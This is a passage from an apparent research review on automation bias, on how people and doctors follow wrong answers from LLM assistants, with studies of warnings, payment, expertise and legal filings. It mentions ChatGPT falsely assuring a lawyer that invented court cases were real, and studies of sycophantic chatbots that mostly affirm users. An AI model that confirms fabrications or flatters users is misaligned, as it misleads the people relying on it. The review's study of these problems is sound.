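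Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of good following to bad, and only on the LSAT. This is surprising, because the word "Verify" made no detectable difference to Skitka's crews. The researchers had asked participants not to consult other sources, so participants could verify an answer only by rereading the question. The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04) and is one of many comparisons between the versions, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. No version of the advice made people's final LSAT answers significantly more accurate than the plain version did.

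Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had made errors. On the LSAT, confidence rose more on average when people chose wrongly between their own answer and the advice than when they chose correctly. The disclaimer produced somewhat better results here too. Among people who adopted the advice, those who saw the disclaimer gained less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right.

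### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 485 people could consult the chatbot on every problem except one, which they solved alone for comparison. About half of them had a 30-second countdown on each problem. The countdown lowered accuracy on the unaided problem from 46.9 to 32.6 percent, but people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the countdown (72.3 percent) as without it (74.6 percent).

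They followed right answers less often under time pressure, 67.4 percent compared with 80.3 percent without it. Part of this drop may come from people who opened the chat and then ran out of time, because the researchers marked unfinished problems as wrong. Among people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, the share who rejected it and found the right one also fell under time pressure, by about 12 points to 6.2 percent.

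The third experiment tested whether people do better when accuracy matters to them. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each problem whether they had been right. They followed 57.7 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers and 92.2 percent of its right ones, a gap of about 35 percentage points. The others, who got neither the rewards nor the feedback, followed 80.0 percent of wrong answers and 87.6 percent of right ones, a gap of about 8 points that could be due to chance.

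Payment and feedback raised accuracy on problems where the chatbot was set to be wrong from 30.7 to 45.5 percent, but they also raised accuracy on the unaided problem from 42.4 to 64.2 percent. The loss from a wrong chatbot therefore rose from about 12 points to about 19, though the increase may be chance, since each person solved only one problem alone. People who tried harder followed fewer wrong answers, but they could also solve more problems without help, so they had more correct answers to lose by consulting the chatbot.

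The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it cannot separate their effects. Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment alone. In their three larger experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong answer, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. Six correct answers would have earned 60 cents, on top of a base payment of only 30 pence.

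Payment made people a little more cautious. When they could choose whether to ask the chatbot, paid participants asked on about 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in one experiment, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in another. Payment also raised the share of correct answers among people with the chatbot from 10 to 17 percent, from 11 to 16 and from 7 to 14, but paid participants without it got 27 to 33 percent right. Some of those who overruled the chatbot may have looked the answer up elsewhere.

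Paid participants with the chatbot still declined only 2 to 8 percent of the questions, compared with 21 to 41 percent for those without it. The researchers had predicted that the chatbot would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign of this in any of the experiments. Payment had a small effect with or without the chatbot.

Under these rules, answering was worthwhile only if the answer was more likely to be right than wrong. In the only experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with the chatbot reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, so answering was consistent with their beliefs, but they were right 17 percent of the time. Payment can make people act more carefully on their beliefs about a chatbot's answer, but it gives them no information about whether the answer is true.

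### Seeing the system fail

Feedback provides some of that information, because a person who copies the chatbot's answer and then learns that it was wrong has seen the chatbot fail. Manzey's students rarely accepted a wrong diagnosis once they had seen the aid fail. Shaw and Nave's participants could see the chatbot fail repeatedly and still followed 58 percent of the wrong answers they received. One likely reason for the difference is that Manzey's students could open a reading that showed whether the diagnosis was right. Someone who knows that a chatbot is often wrong about puzzles still has to solve the next puzzle to check its answer.

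Chatbots can also fail at tasks people find easy while succeeding at tasks people find hard. Someone who sees a system fail at a simple task might reasonably distrust it with harder ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether people react this way. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants could compare each result with a sketch of the correct diagram, and afterwards saw a summary of how often the tool had failed.

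They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, earning 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. For each task, the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

People who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24 cents, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. Whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference, with average bids of 23 and 25 cents (about 1 cent apart before rounding). Failures on easy diagrams slightly lowered people's general opinion of how useful AI is to them, but hardly affected their bids.

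Participants also reacted little to the number of failures. If they had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, a try would have been worth about 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five, a fall of 20 cents. Their bids fell by 6 cents. They also bid less than the tool's record justified, especially when that record was good, so if anything they appear to have underused it. But they had to write the description for the tool themselves, and some may have doubted their ability to do that.

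In an exploratory analysis, Anthis and colleagues found that one subgroup, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, did bid less after seeing five failures on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones. They suggest that people who know less about AI have weaker expectations of how it performs. People who follow the subject may already know that it fails at unexpected tasks.

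The failures on easy diagrams may not have seemed strange enough to affect the bids. Even the hardest diagrams in the demonstration had only seven boxes and a fork, and a person could draw any of them. The result might be different for a system that solves a difficult proof and then miscounts the letters in a word. The sketch and the summary also made every failure obvious, so the bids measure people's willingness to use a tool after its errors have been pointed out, not whether they would notice an error on their own.

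### Who resisted wrong answers

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, the 170 of 485 participants who used the chatbot once or never did about as well as people working alone, whether it was set to be right or wrong. Without the countdown, those participants solved 51.5 percent of the problems, while people who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 80.0 percent when it was set to be right and 20.4 percent when it was set to be wrong.

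Among people who consulted the assistant, trust was the most consistent predictor of following a wrong answer. In the first experiment, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about three and a half times the odds of following a wrong answer as people with average trust. Trust also predicted following wrong answers in the second experiment. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the problems, so their answers, like those of Skitka's students, may reflect what they had just done.

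In the first experiment, people who did well on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to follow wrong answers. The odds for someone who scored one standard deviation above average were about a quarter of those for an average scorer. This is unsurprising, since someone who can solve the puzzle can check the chatbot's answer. Scores did not predict who followed wrong answers in the second experiment, but they did when Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments. People who said they enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less often in the first experiment, but when they did consult it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its mistakes.

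## Do trained professionals catch the errors of LLM assistants?

Researchers have tested doctors more directly than other professionals, and doctors catch some errors and miss others. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their answers. For each case, they could choose to consult a recommendation from GPT-4o, and they could also use their ordinary reference sources. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six.

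According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025), doctors earned points for listing three possible diagnoses, giving the findings for and against each, choosing the most likely one, and proposing up to three next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

Doctors with sound recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference in the preprint was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. On the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5 and 76.1 percent.

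The 14-point gap is an average over all six cases, so it understates the effect of the three with errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the doctors shown errors scored about 28 points lower on the other three. Only about 70 percent of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research. Doctors who never opened a recommendation couldn't be misled by it, so the gap was probably larger among those who did.

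The trial had no group without AI, so it is harder to say how much of that loss is automation bias. As in Dratsch's mammogram study, part of the gap, possibly a large part, may come from losing the help of correct recommendations. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), a trade publication, describes another Pakistani trial in which 58 doctors diagnosed six cases. Those with an LLM scored 71.4 percent, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6 percent. The two trials' cases and doctors may have differed too much for a direct comparison. But if Qazi's doctors would have scored near 43 percent without AI, even the group with errors in half of its recommendations scored higher than it would have without them.

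The score also does not measure how many doctors adopted a planted error. A doctor who accepted a wrong top diagnosis could still earn points for plausible alternatives and sensible next steps, and one who rejected it could lose points for other reasons.

With 22 doctors in each group, a few unusually careful or careless people could shift the result, though the interval excludes a trivial difference. The small number of errors worries me more. Each doctor in the second group met three planted errors, and a different three might have been much easier or harder to spot. The cases were also fictitious, so doctors could not ask the patient another question, and no one would suffer from a mistake. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial shows that 20 hours of training did not remove the problem, but not whether it helped.

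### A warning light for doubtful advice

The same team then tested a way to reduce the harm. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model, and again planted serious errors in three. This time both groups of doctors received the errors, and one group also received a nudge, a change in how the advice appears that doesn't restrict people's choices.

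According to the trial's registration, the nudge had two parts. The top of the panel showed doctors how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical datasets, and a traffic light appeared next to each recommendation. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the mean rating determined the light. It was red if the mean was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100 percent, and green only if all three ratings were 100 percent. Doctors read prepared text and could not chat with the model, so skill at prompting was not a factor.

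Qazi and colleagues found that doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the nudge seems to have helped, though the true gain could be small. Which cases it helped with is less clear, because the 7.6 points cover both sound and flawed recommendations. Doctors may have caught more planted errors, made better use of good advice when the light was reassuring, or both. If the whole gain came from the flawed cases, doctors would have scored about 15 points higher on those cases.

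The traffic light reminded doctors to be careful, but it also gave them new evidence about the case by showing which recommendations other models had rated as doubtful. This may be why it improved scores when the coloured words in Bo and colleagues' experiment did not make people's final LSAT answers more accurate. Doctors could also use their medical knowledge and reference sources to follow up on a red light. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the light together, so either may account for most of the improvement.

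Tests with planted errors probably overstate how well a light of this kind works. The researchers took advice from a strong model and made it worse, and other strong models should detect the damage easily. A mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own may be harder to detect, because one of the three judges is the model that made it and the other two may well make the same mistake. The light could then be orange or even green beside a wrong diagnosis. A doctor who had learned to check only advice marked red would miss the error. This would be an omission error in the original sense, with the light in the role of Skitka's monitoring aid.

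### Errors that nobody planted

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a diagnostic assistant without planting errors in its suggestions. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid's public health service each held 20 spoken consultations with a patient simulated by GPT-4o. The assistant, which also used OpenAI models, listened to every consultation and produced suggestions, and the study randomized whether the doctor saw them. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

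Because the assistant also ran silently in the unaided consultations, the researchers had an unaided baseline for its own mistakes, which most experiments lack.

Doctors could see the assistant's leading suggestion in 140 consultations, and it was wrong in 51 of them. In 29 of those 51, or 57 percent, the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion. In another 47 consultations, the suggestion was wrong but hidden from the doctor, and the first diagnosis still matched it 19 times, or 40 percent. Most of the agreement therefore came from doctors making the same error as the assistant on their own. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8, which is compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

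From the counts that Cusacovich and colleagues give, doctors' first diagnoses matched a correct suggestion in 73 of 89 consultations (82 percent) when they could see it and in 47 of 73 (64 percent) when they couldn't. Seeing the suggestion therefore raised agreement by about 18 points when it was right and about 17 points when it was wrong. If doctors had been good at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, the first increase should have been much larger than the second. With so few consultations, the true increases could differ by more than these estimates do.

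The doctors still did better with the assistant overall. They could give up to three final answers, and these included a correct diagnosis in 75 percent of consultations with the assistant and 65 percent without it. The comparison somewhat favours the assistant, because the researchers did not let the doctors consult anything else, whereas family doctors can normally look things up.

On the easiest quarter of cases, however, doctors with the assistant did worse than doctors without it, by an adjusted 7.7 points, while on the hardest quarter they did 43.9 points better. It makes sense that advice does more harm where the doctor already knows the answer, but the way the researchers defined difficulty would exaggerate the pattern. They based it on how the unaided doctors had done, with only about three unaided consultations per case, so some cases will have counted as easy or hard because those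 few doctors were lucky or unlucky.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that looked for signs that specialists copied from a chatbot called PreA. The trial compared the notes of specialists whose patients had used PreA with those of specialists whose patients had not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the notes did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The paper calls this "compelling evidence" that the specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

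I think that goes too far. If the chatbot's assessments mostly agreed with what the doctors would have written anyway, copying them would have changed the notes very little. The researchers also didn't plant errors to see whether the doctors would catch them. The result is evidence against a wholesale change in how these doctors worked, but it is little evidence of what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

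### Good advice left unused

Professionals can also fail to benefit from an LLM assistant when it is right. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to GPT-4 improved doctors' diagnoses. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 American doctors worked through up to six cases in an hour. The median score was 76 percent for doctors with GPT-4 and conventional resources and 74 percent for those with conventional resources alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

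The doctors had access to a model that did much better than they did, yet they did almost the same as they would have without it. This looks like under-reliance on a large scale, but a score at the end of a case can't show whether a doctor rejected a helpful answer or never saw one. A model's answer depends on what the user types, and one proposed explanation is that the doctors had little practice in prompting. If so, some of them never saw the answer that would have helped. Others may have seen it and preferred their own, as most of Dzindolet's students did when they bet on themselves instead of the detector.

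By contrast, in the trial of 58 Pakistani doctors, access to an LLM was associated with a gain of almost 29 points. The unaided doctors in that trial scored 43 percent, compared with 74 percent in the American one, so they had much more room to improve. The two results therefore don't show that Pakistani doctors are more credulous about chatbots than American doctors.

These results complicate any plan to make doctors more suspicious in general. Doctors who ignored every recommendation would have avoided all of Qazi's planted errors, but they would also have lost any benefit from the sound recommendations. Doctors need to be able to tell sound recommendations from faulty ones, and experience might be expected to help with this.

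### Does experience protect?

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 153 primary care physicians each diagnosed skin disease from 12 photographs, with and without advice from an image classifier that was right about 79 percent of the time. Some physicians saw only the classifier's answer. Others also saw a heat map of the image, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process pictures. GPT-4V justified the classifier's answer, whether or not it was correct, and did not make its own diagnosis.

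In a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, physicians working alone listed the right diagnosis first in 11.5 percent of cases, and AI advice raised this by about 21 points. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whatever type of explanation came with it. Members of the public had the easier task of telling melanomas from harmless moles, but their accuracy fell by 14.6 points when the classifier was wrong and came with no explanation, and by 21.1 points when the language model's explanation supported the wrong answer. A university article about the study, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, describes clinical expertise as a "firewall".

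The firewall may be partly an artefact of the physicians' low accuracy without advice, which was 11.5 percent. Each physician saw about two and a half wrong suggestions on average, or roughly 380 in all. If they did as well on those images as on the rest, they would have got only about 44 right without advice, so copying every wrong suggestion could have lowered their accuracy on these images by at most 11.5 points. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with the classifier's wrong diagnosis would not have changed their accuracy, although that is also over-reliance.

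To separate the effect of experience from the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues gave the same images to 320 medical students. More of the students were "deferential", meaning that they answered correctly only when the AI was right. But a person who ignored the AI and knew little about skin disease would usually get this label too. Someone with an 11.5 percent chance of being right on each image would get two or three images all wrong about three times in four. The students' higher rate may therefore reflect weaker knowledge as much as a greater readiness to defer.

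The timing of the advice also seemed to matter. In half of the experiment's conditions, people saw the advice first, and in the others they had to commit to an answer before seeing it. Final accuracy was about the same either way. But among physicians who saw the language model's explanations, the share whom the researchers counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. Orson Xu, the lead author, told Columbia that explanations shown first produced "particularly strong deference" even in physicians. The experiment divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, or about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference amounts to three or four people. That is enough to justify a larger trial, but too few to support a rule about how every clinic should arrange its software.

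*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* gives more convincing evidence that specialist knowledge matters. Lists of possible diagnoses from a language model significantly improved the diagnoses of doctors with less experience of these rare blood disorders, but not those of specialists. Most of the benefit disappeared when the model's output was biased, and having the model reason at greater length did not restore it. The less experienced doctors therefore gained most from the advice but also had the most to lose when it was wrong. Cusacovich and colleagues saw the same pattern among their 13 doctors. The assistant added an estimated 35 points to the accuracy of the weakest quarter and had no detectable effect on the strongest, although the researchers again measured ability from only a handful of unaided consultations.

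In Dratsch's mammogram study, experience reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it, and the same is probably true with LLM assistants. The most likely reason is that specialists can often tell a diagnosis is wrong by comparing it with what they already know, much as the better reasoners in Shaw and Nave's first experiment could check the chatbot's answer to a puzzle. If so, a medical degree gives little protection outside the doctor's own field, and a course on language models gives little to a doctor who lacks the knowledge to judge the answer. The Pakistani result fits this explanation, but nobody has yet tested it by giving the same doctors cases inside and outside their speciality.

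Doctors' own accounts are a poor guide to whether they catch LLM errors. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, researchers interviewed trainee general practitioners in Germany, most of whom had seen chatbots give false information or invent references. One said they would "never simply adopt" an AI's answer. Some thought that younger or less experienced doctors were more at risk, and three admitted that an answer had once nearly swayed them. The trainees are probably sincere, but people can break a rule they know, as the airline pilots did when they shut down a healthy engine in the simulator.

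### Invented cases in court

The most public evidence from ordinary work comes from lawyers. A chatbot asked for precedents may give the name, date and reference of a court decision that does not exist. In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that relied on such decisions. One of the lawyers had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT, the source of the false decisions, whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was.

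Citing a nonexistent case in a brief is an unusually clear commission error, because a lawyer can look up a decision in a legal database, usually within minutes, and has a professional duty to do so. The difficulty of the law doesn't excuse the error either, since a lawyer who finds that a case doesn't exist needs no further expertise to know that it can't go in the brief.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It contained more than 500 cases by the end of 2025. Not all of them involve trained professionals, since many people wrote their own filings without a lawyer.

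A count like this proves that people file chatbot output without checking it, and that some lawyers do so despite their training and the threat of a fine. It can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with an LLM. The 500 recorded cases would be one in a hundred if there were 50,000 such filings, but one in ten thousand if there were five million. Growth in the count doesn't reveal the rate either, because it could come from more lawyers using chatbots, from judges and opponents looking harder for invented cases, or from lawyers becoming more careless.

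The count of cases is incomplete because an invented citation enters the database only if somebody notices it and a court then mentions it in a decision. The count also leaves out the chatbot inventions that lawyers catch and delete before filing. Checking every citation in a random sample of filings would give a better estimate of how many contain invented cases, but researchers would also need the drafts to learn what share of a chatbot's inventions lawyers catch.

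## Do people defer more to a chatbot than to other sources of advice?

People often follow a chatbot's wrong answers, but they might follow the same answers just as readily from a search engine, a dashboard or another person. Testing whether people defer more to chatbots requires comparing chatbots with another source on the same task. Researchers who have done this found that people like getting advice from an LLM, and that a longer explanation makes them more confident that an answer is right. There is less evidence that people defer more to a chatbot, and the most direct evidence comes from one experiment on loan applications.

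### What might make a chatbot persuasive

Several features of LLM assistants could increase reliance on them: fluent explanations, a confident tone, agreement with the user, coverage of many subjects and the lack of a separate instrument to check their answers against. Researchers have isolated the effects of some of these features, but the effects of the rest are conjecture.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of the explanation separately from the confidence of its wording. They had three language models write nine versions of each of their answers to exam and trivia questions, combining three levels of stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. For each question,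 the 179 participants saw one version and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

Confident wording raised these estimates strongly. That is reasonable if a model's wording is confident only when its answer is likely to be right, but a problem if it is always confident. Longer explanations also raised the estimates, which is harder to justify because they did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, people rated the right one higher about 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with no explanation, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

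Steyvers and colleagues therefore isolated the effects of tone and length, but not of fluency, since no participant saw a clumsily written version of the same explanation. They also measured belief more than reliance. Participants did choose their own answers to the exam questions afterward, and 82 percent of those choices agreed with the model. They had little reason to disagree, since they were right 33 percent of the time when they overruled the model, and the model was right on 39 percent of those same questions.

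In a further analysis, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the replies whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. For these replies, people's estimates better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate.

Studies of sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with the user, mostly don't measure whether people ignore evidence they could have checked. Cheng and colleagues, for example, reported in *Science* in 2026 that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to act for the benefit of others and more dependent on the AI. Shaw and Nave used only tempting wrong answers, so they could not isolate the effect of agreement.

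People may defer more to a chatbot because it answers questions on many subjects, but this is still conjecture. Someone who has had good answers about cooking and spreadsheets might expect a good answer about tax law, whereas people don't expect a single-purpose device such as a fire alarm to help with other subjects. Researchers could test this by letting people learn how reliable a chatbot is in one subject and then giving them wrong answers in another.

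The lack of a separate instrument to check against is another plausible cause, since Manzey's students skipped more checks when checking was harder. Isolating its effect would take an experiment that gave everyone the same chatbot answer but gave only some people an accurate instrument to check it against. None of the comparisons between chatbots and other sources did this.

### Chatbots and search engines

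The obvious alternative to a chatbot is often a web search. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked people to imagine running a delivery business and to choose between pairs of SUVs. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some participants used a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing, which returned links. The others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model current at the time of the 2023 experiment. This tool answered each query directly but could not hold a conversation.

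People with the AI tool took 1.6 minutes per choice on average, compared with 3.4 minutes for people with the search engine. The two groups did about equally well on the first four pairs, choosing correctly 95 and 92 percent of the time. The fifth pair included a Toyota 4Runner, chosen because GPT-3.5 often gave its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that pair, 47 percent of people with the AI tool chose correctly, compared with 93 percent of people with the search engine.

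Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 27 received a wrong answer on the fifth pair, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle. The other 24 received accurate information and chose correctly. This group included all 11 people who had made four or more queries, though none of them had caught an error. They seem to have avoided it by asking simpler questions, which the model could answer. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked about the same vehicle or measurement again.

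All 27 people followed the LLM's wrong figure, which is remarkable even for a group that small. But this does not show that people defer more to an LLM than to a web page, because the search engine mostly led people to correct figures. A fair test would have put the same wrong figure into the search results, and people might have copied it just as readily. The search engine's advantage may be that a list of results lets people notice when two pages disagree.

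The participants did not notice the difference in quality. Both groups rated their results as about equally reliable, and those with the AI tool enjoyed the task much more, rating it 4.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1 for the other group.

Spatharioti and colleagues then tested a colour-coded warning on 120 people, all of whom had the AI tool. They used an older model, GPT-3, because they could see the probability it assigned to each number it generated. One group saw plain text, another saw numbers with a probability of 50 percent or less in red, and a third saw those numbers in red and the rest in green. On the pair that the model tended to get wrong, 26 percent of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53 percent of those who saw only red and 58 percent of those who saw both colours.

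The colour highlighting worked by getting people to ask again. Among people who began that comparison by asking the tool the whole question, 15 of 31 with highlighting made a useful follow-up query. Only two of 19 with plain text did so in either that comparison or the one before it.

Highlighting worked better here than in Bo and colleagues' LSAT experiment, probably because a second query about an SUV was almost certain to help. The researchers had given the model the true measurements for every query except the first one about the difficult pair. In ordinary use, a chatbot may repeat its mistake, and highlighting would then take up people's time without correcting their answer.

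In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true with the help of retrieved passages, an LLM's explanation or both. They were overconfident when they were wrong. But those who read only an explanation were less confident than those who read passages, whether they were right or wrong.

### Advice from another person

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with a human adviser in live conversation. People entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without advice. The researchers recruited about 150 decision-makers for each group and told them truthfully what kind of adviser they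 had.

People rated ChatGPT as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the advisers were strangers who had no special knowledge and made little effort. ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for the human advisers, and gave reasons for its recommendations far more often.

People planned to donate £25.80 on average after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect. Compared with no advice, the results are compatible with ChatGPT doing anything from lowering donations by about £10 to raising them by about £1.

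This result doesn't show that people resist a chatbot's influence, because ChatGPT mostly agreed with them. It affirmed what the person was inclined to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. When an adviser endorses what someone already plans to do, following the advice doesn't show deference. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how much to donate, it answered £97, the full amount, all 20 times. In conversations with participants, it suggested about £37 on average when it named an amount, almost the same as the human advisers. The experiment would have been a much stronger test of ChatGPT's influence if it had argued for £97 in those conversations.

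A donation also has no correct amount, so the experiment could not have measured automation bias even if ChatGPT had changed how much people gave. It does show that a large difference in trust need not produce a difference in behaviour. People who found their adviser more agreeable also tended to find it less manipulative, whether or not it was human. This correlation fits the worry about sycophancy, but it does not show that agreement caused the better ratings.

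### The label "AI"

ChatGPT and the human advisers wrote different advice, so the source was not the only difference between them. To isolate its effect, researchers give everyone the same advice and change only the label. *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) is the study usually cited. It reports an experiment in which people made decisions for money and had some information of their own. Just knowing that the advice came from an AI led people to rely on it too much. They followed it even when it contradicted that information and their own assessment, often with worse results for themselves and third parties.

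That is close to Mosier and Skitka's original idea of automation bias, because participants had contrary evidence. However, the effect of the label varies across experiments. Maier and colleagues cite work by Leib and colleagues, published the same year, in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a person or an AI. In other experiments, people trusted advice more when they believed it came from a human expert. The effect probably depends a great deal on whom the AI is compared with, since it may look impressive beside an anonymous stranger and much less so beside a specialist. Participants in Skitka's written scenarios also showed no general preference for a computer.

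Label experiments also cannot show whether people defer to chatbots because of how chatbots write. These experiments test what people believe about AI, so they would give the same result for a chatbot and for a one-word output with the same label.

### When rejecting an answer takes work

Someone who rejects a chatbot's answer usually has to produce another one, whereas an operator who ignores a false alarm has nothing more to do. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra work makes people more willing to accept errors. They wrote the suggestions themselves rather than using a live AI system, modelled the errors on mistakes that LLMs had made in the same task, and told participants that the suggestions came from "the AI".

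The 2,784 participants looked at ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a suggested figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions in a given year, which participants marked correct or incorrect. Half also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion incorrect. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

People who had to supply a correction marked fewer suggestions as incorrect and let more errors through. Both groups had the evidence they needed on the screen, so the difference came from the work of correcting, not the difficulty of checking. This supports the old explanation that people defer to save effort.

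People who had to supply corrections missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. It was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for people who only had to mark errors, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. One table probably contributed to this result, since people reluctant to object would do better on it. Its suggestion was right, but only 21 percent of participants accepted it, because seeing why it was right required knowing how companies account for purchased electricity.

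Whether participants caught an error depended far more on the kind of error than on the extra work. They caught 82 percent of the suggestions with altered digits and about 77 percent of those that took a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules of the task. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how many of these mistakes people would have made alone.

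Beck and colleagues also made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, but this had no effect on how people treated the later ones. Manzey's students, by contrast, became much more careful after one early failure. This may be because Beck's participants never learned whether their answers were right, so anyone who missed the early errors had no reason to think the AI had failed. Offering Beck's participants a bonus for being in the most accurate tenth also made no difference.

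Participants' attitudes to AI did predict their performance. About 1,200 of them had completed a survey on AI and automation a week earlier, and those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Because the survey came first, they could not have adjusted their answers to fit their behaviour in the task, whereas participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments could have.

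### The same recommendation with and without a chatbot

The most direct test gives everyone the same recommendation and lets only some of them discuss it with a chatbot. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) came close to this. In its two-stage design, 306 people judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy and received predictions from an AI model that was right 70 percent of the time.

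One group saw only the prediction, much as users of an older decision aid would. Another could explore a dashboard with charts showing which facts about the applicant had influenced the model. Two groups got the same kinds of explanation through a scripted chat, where they chose questions from menus. One script also steered people back to the facts they had named as reasons for their own decision. The last group could type any question to an assistant built on GPT-4, which used the same explanation tools and put the results into words.

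| How people could explore the prediction | Average time | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | Switched from a right answer to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 22 minutes | 35% | 43% |
| Dashboard | 34 minutes | 50% | 71% |
| Scripted chat | 52 minutes | 60% | 77% |
| Scripted chat that raised the person's own reasons | 45 minutes | 52% | 74% |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 62 minutes | 48% | 89% |

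*Time is for the whole session. The last column is the reversal rate, calculated from the share of such cases in which people kept their own right answer.*

Every kind of explanation made people more likely to abandon a right answer. People did this most often with GPT-4, significantly more than with the dashboard, and they were not correspondingly better at accepting right advice. GPT-4 users also spent the longest on the task, so they can't have deferred simply to finish quickly. They were worse than the other groups given explanations at naming the facts that had driven the prediction. He and colleagues suggest that the explanations made people think they understood the system better than they did.

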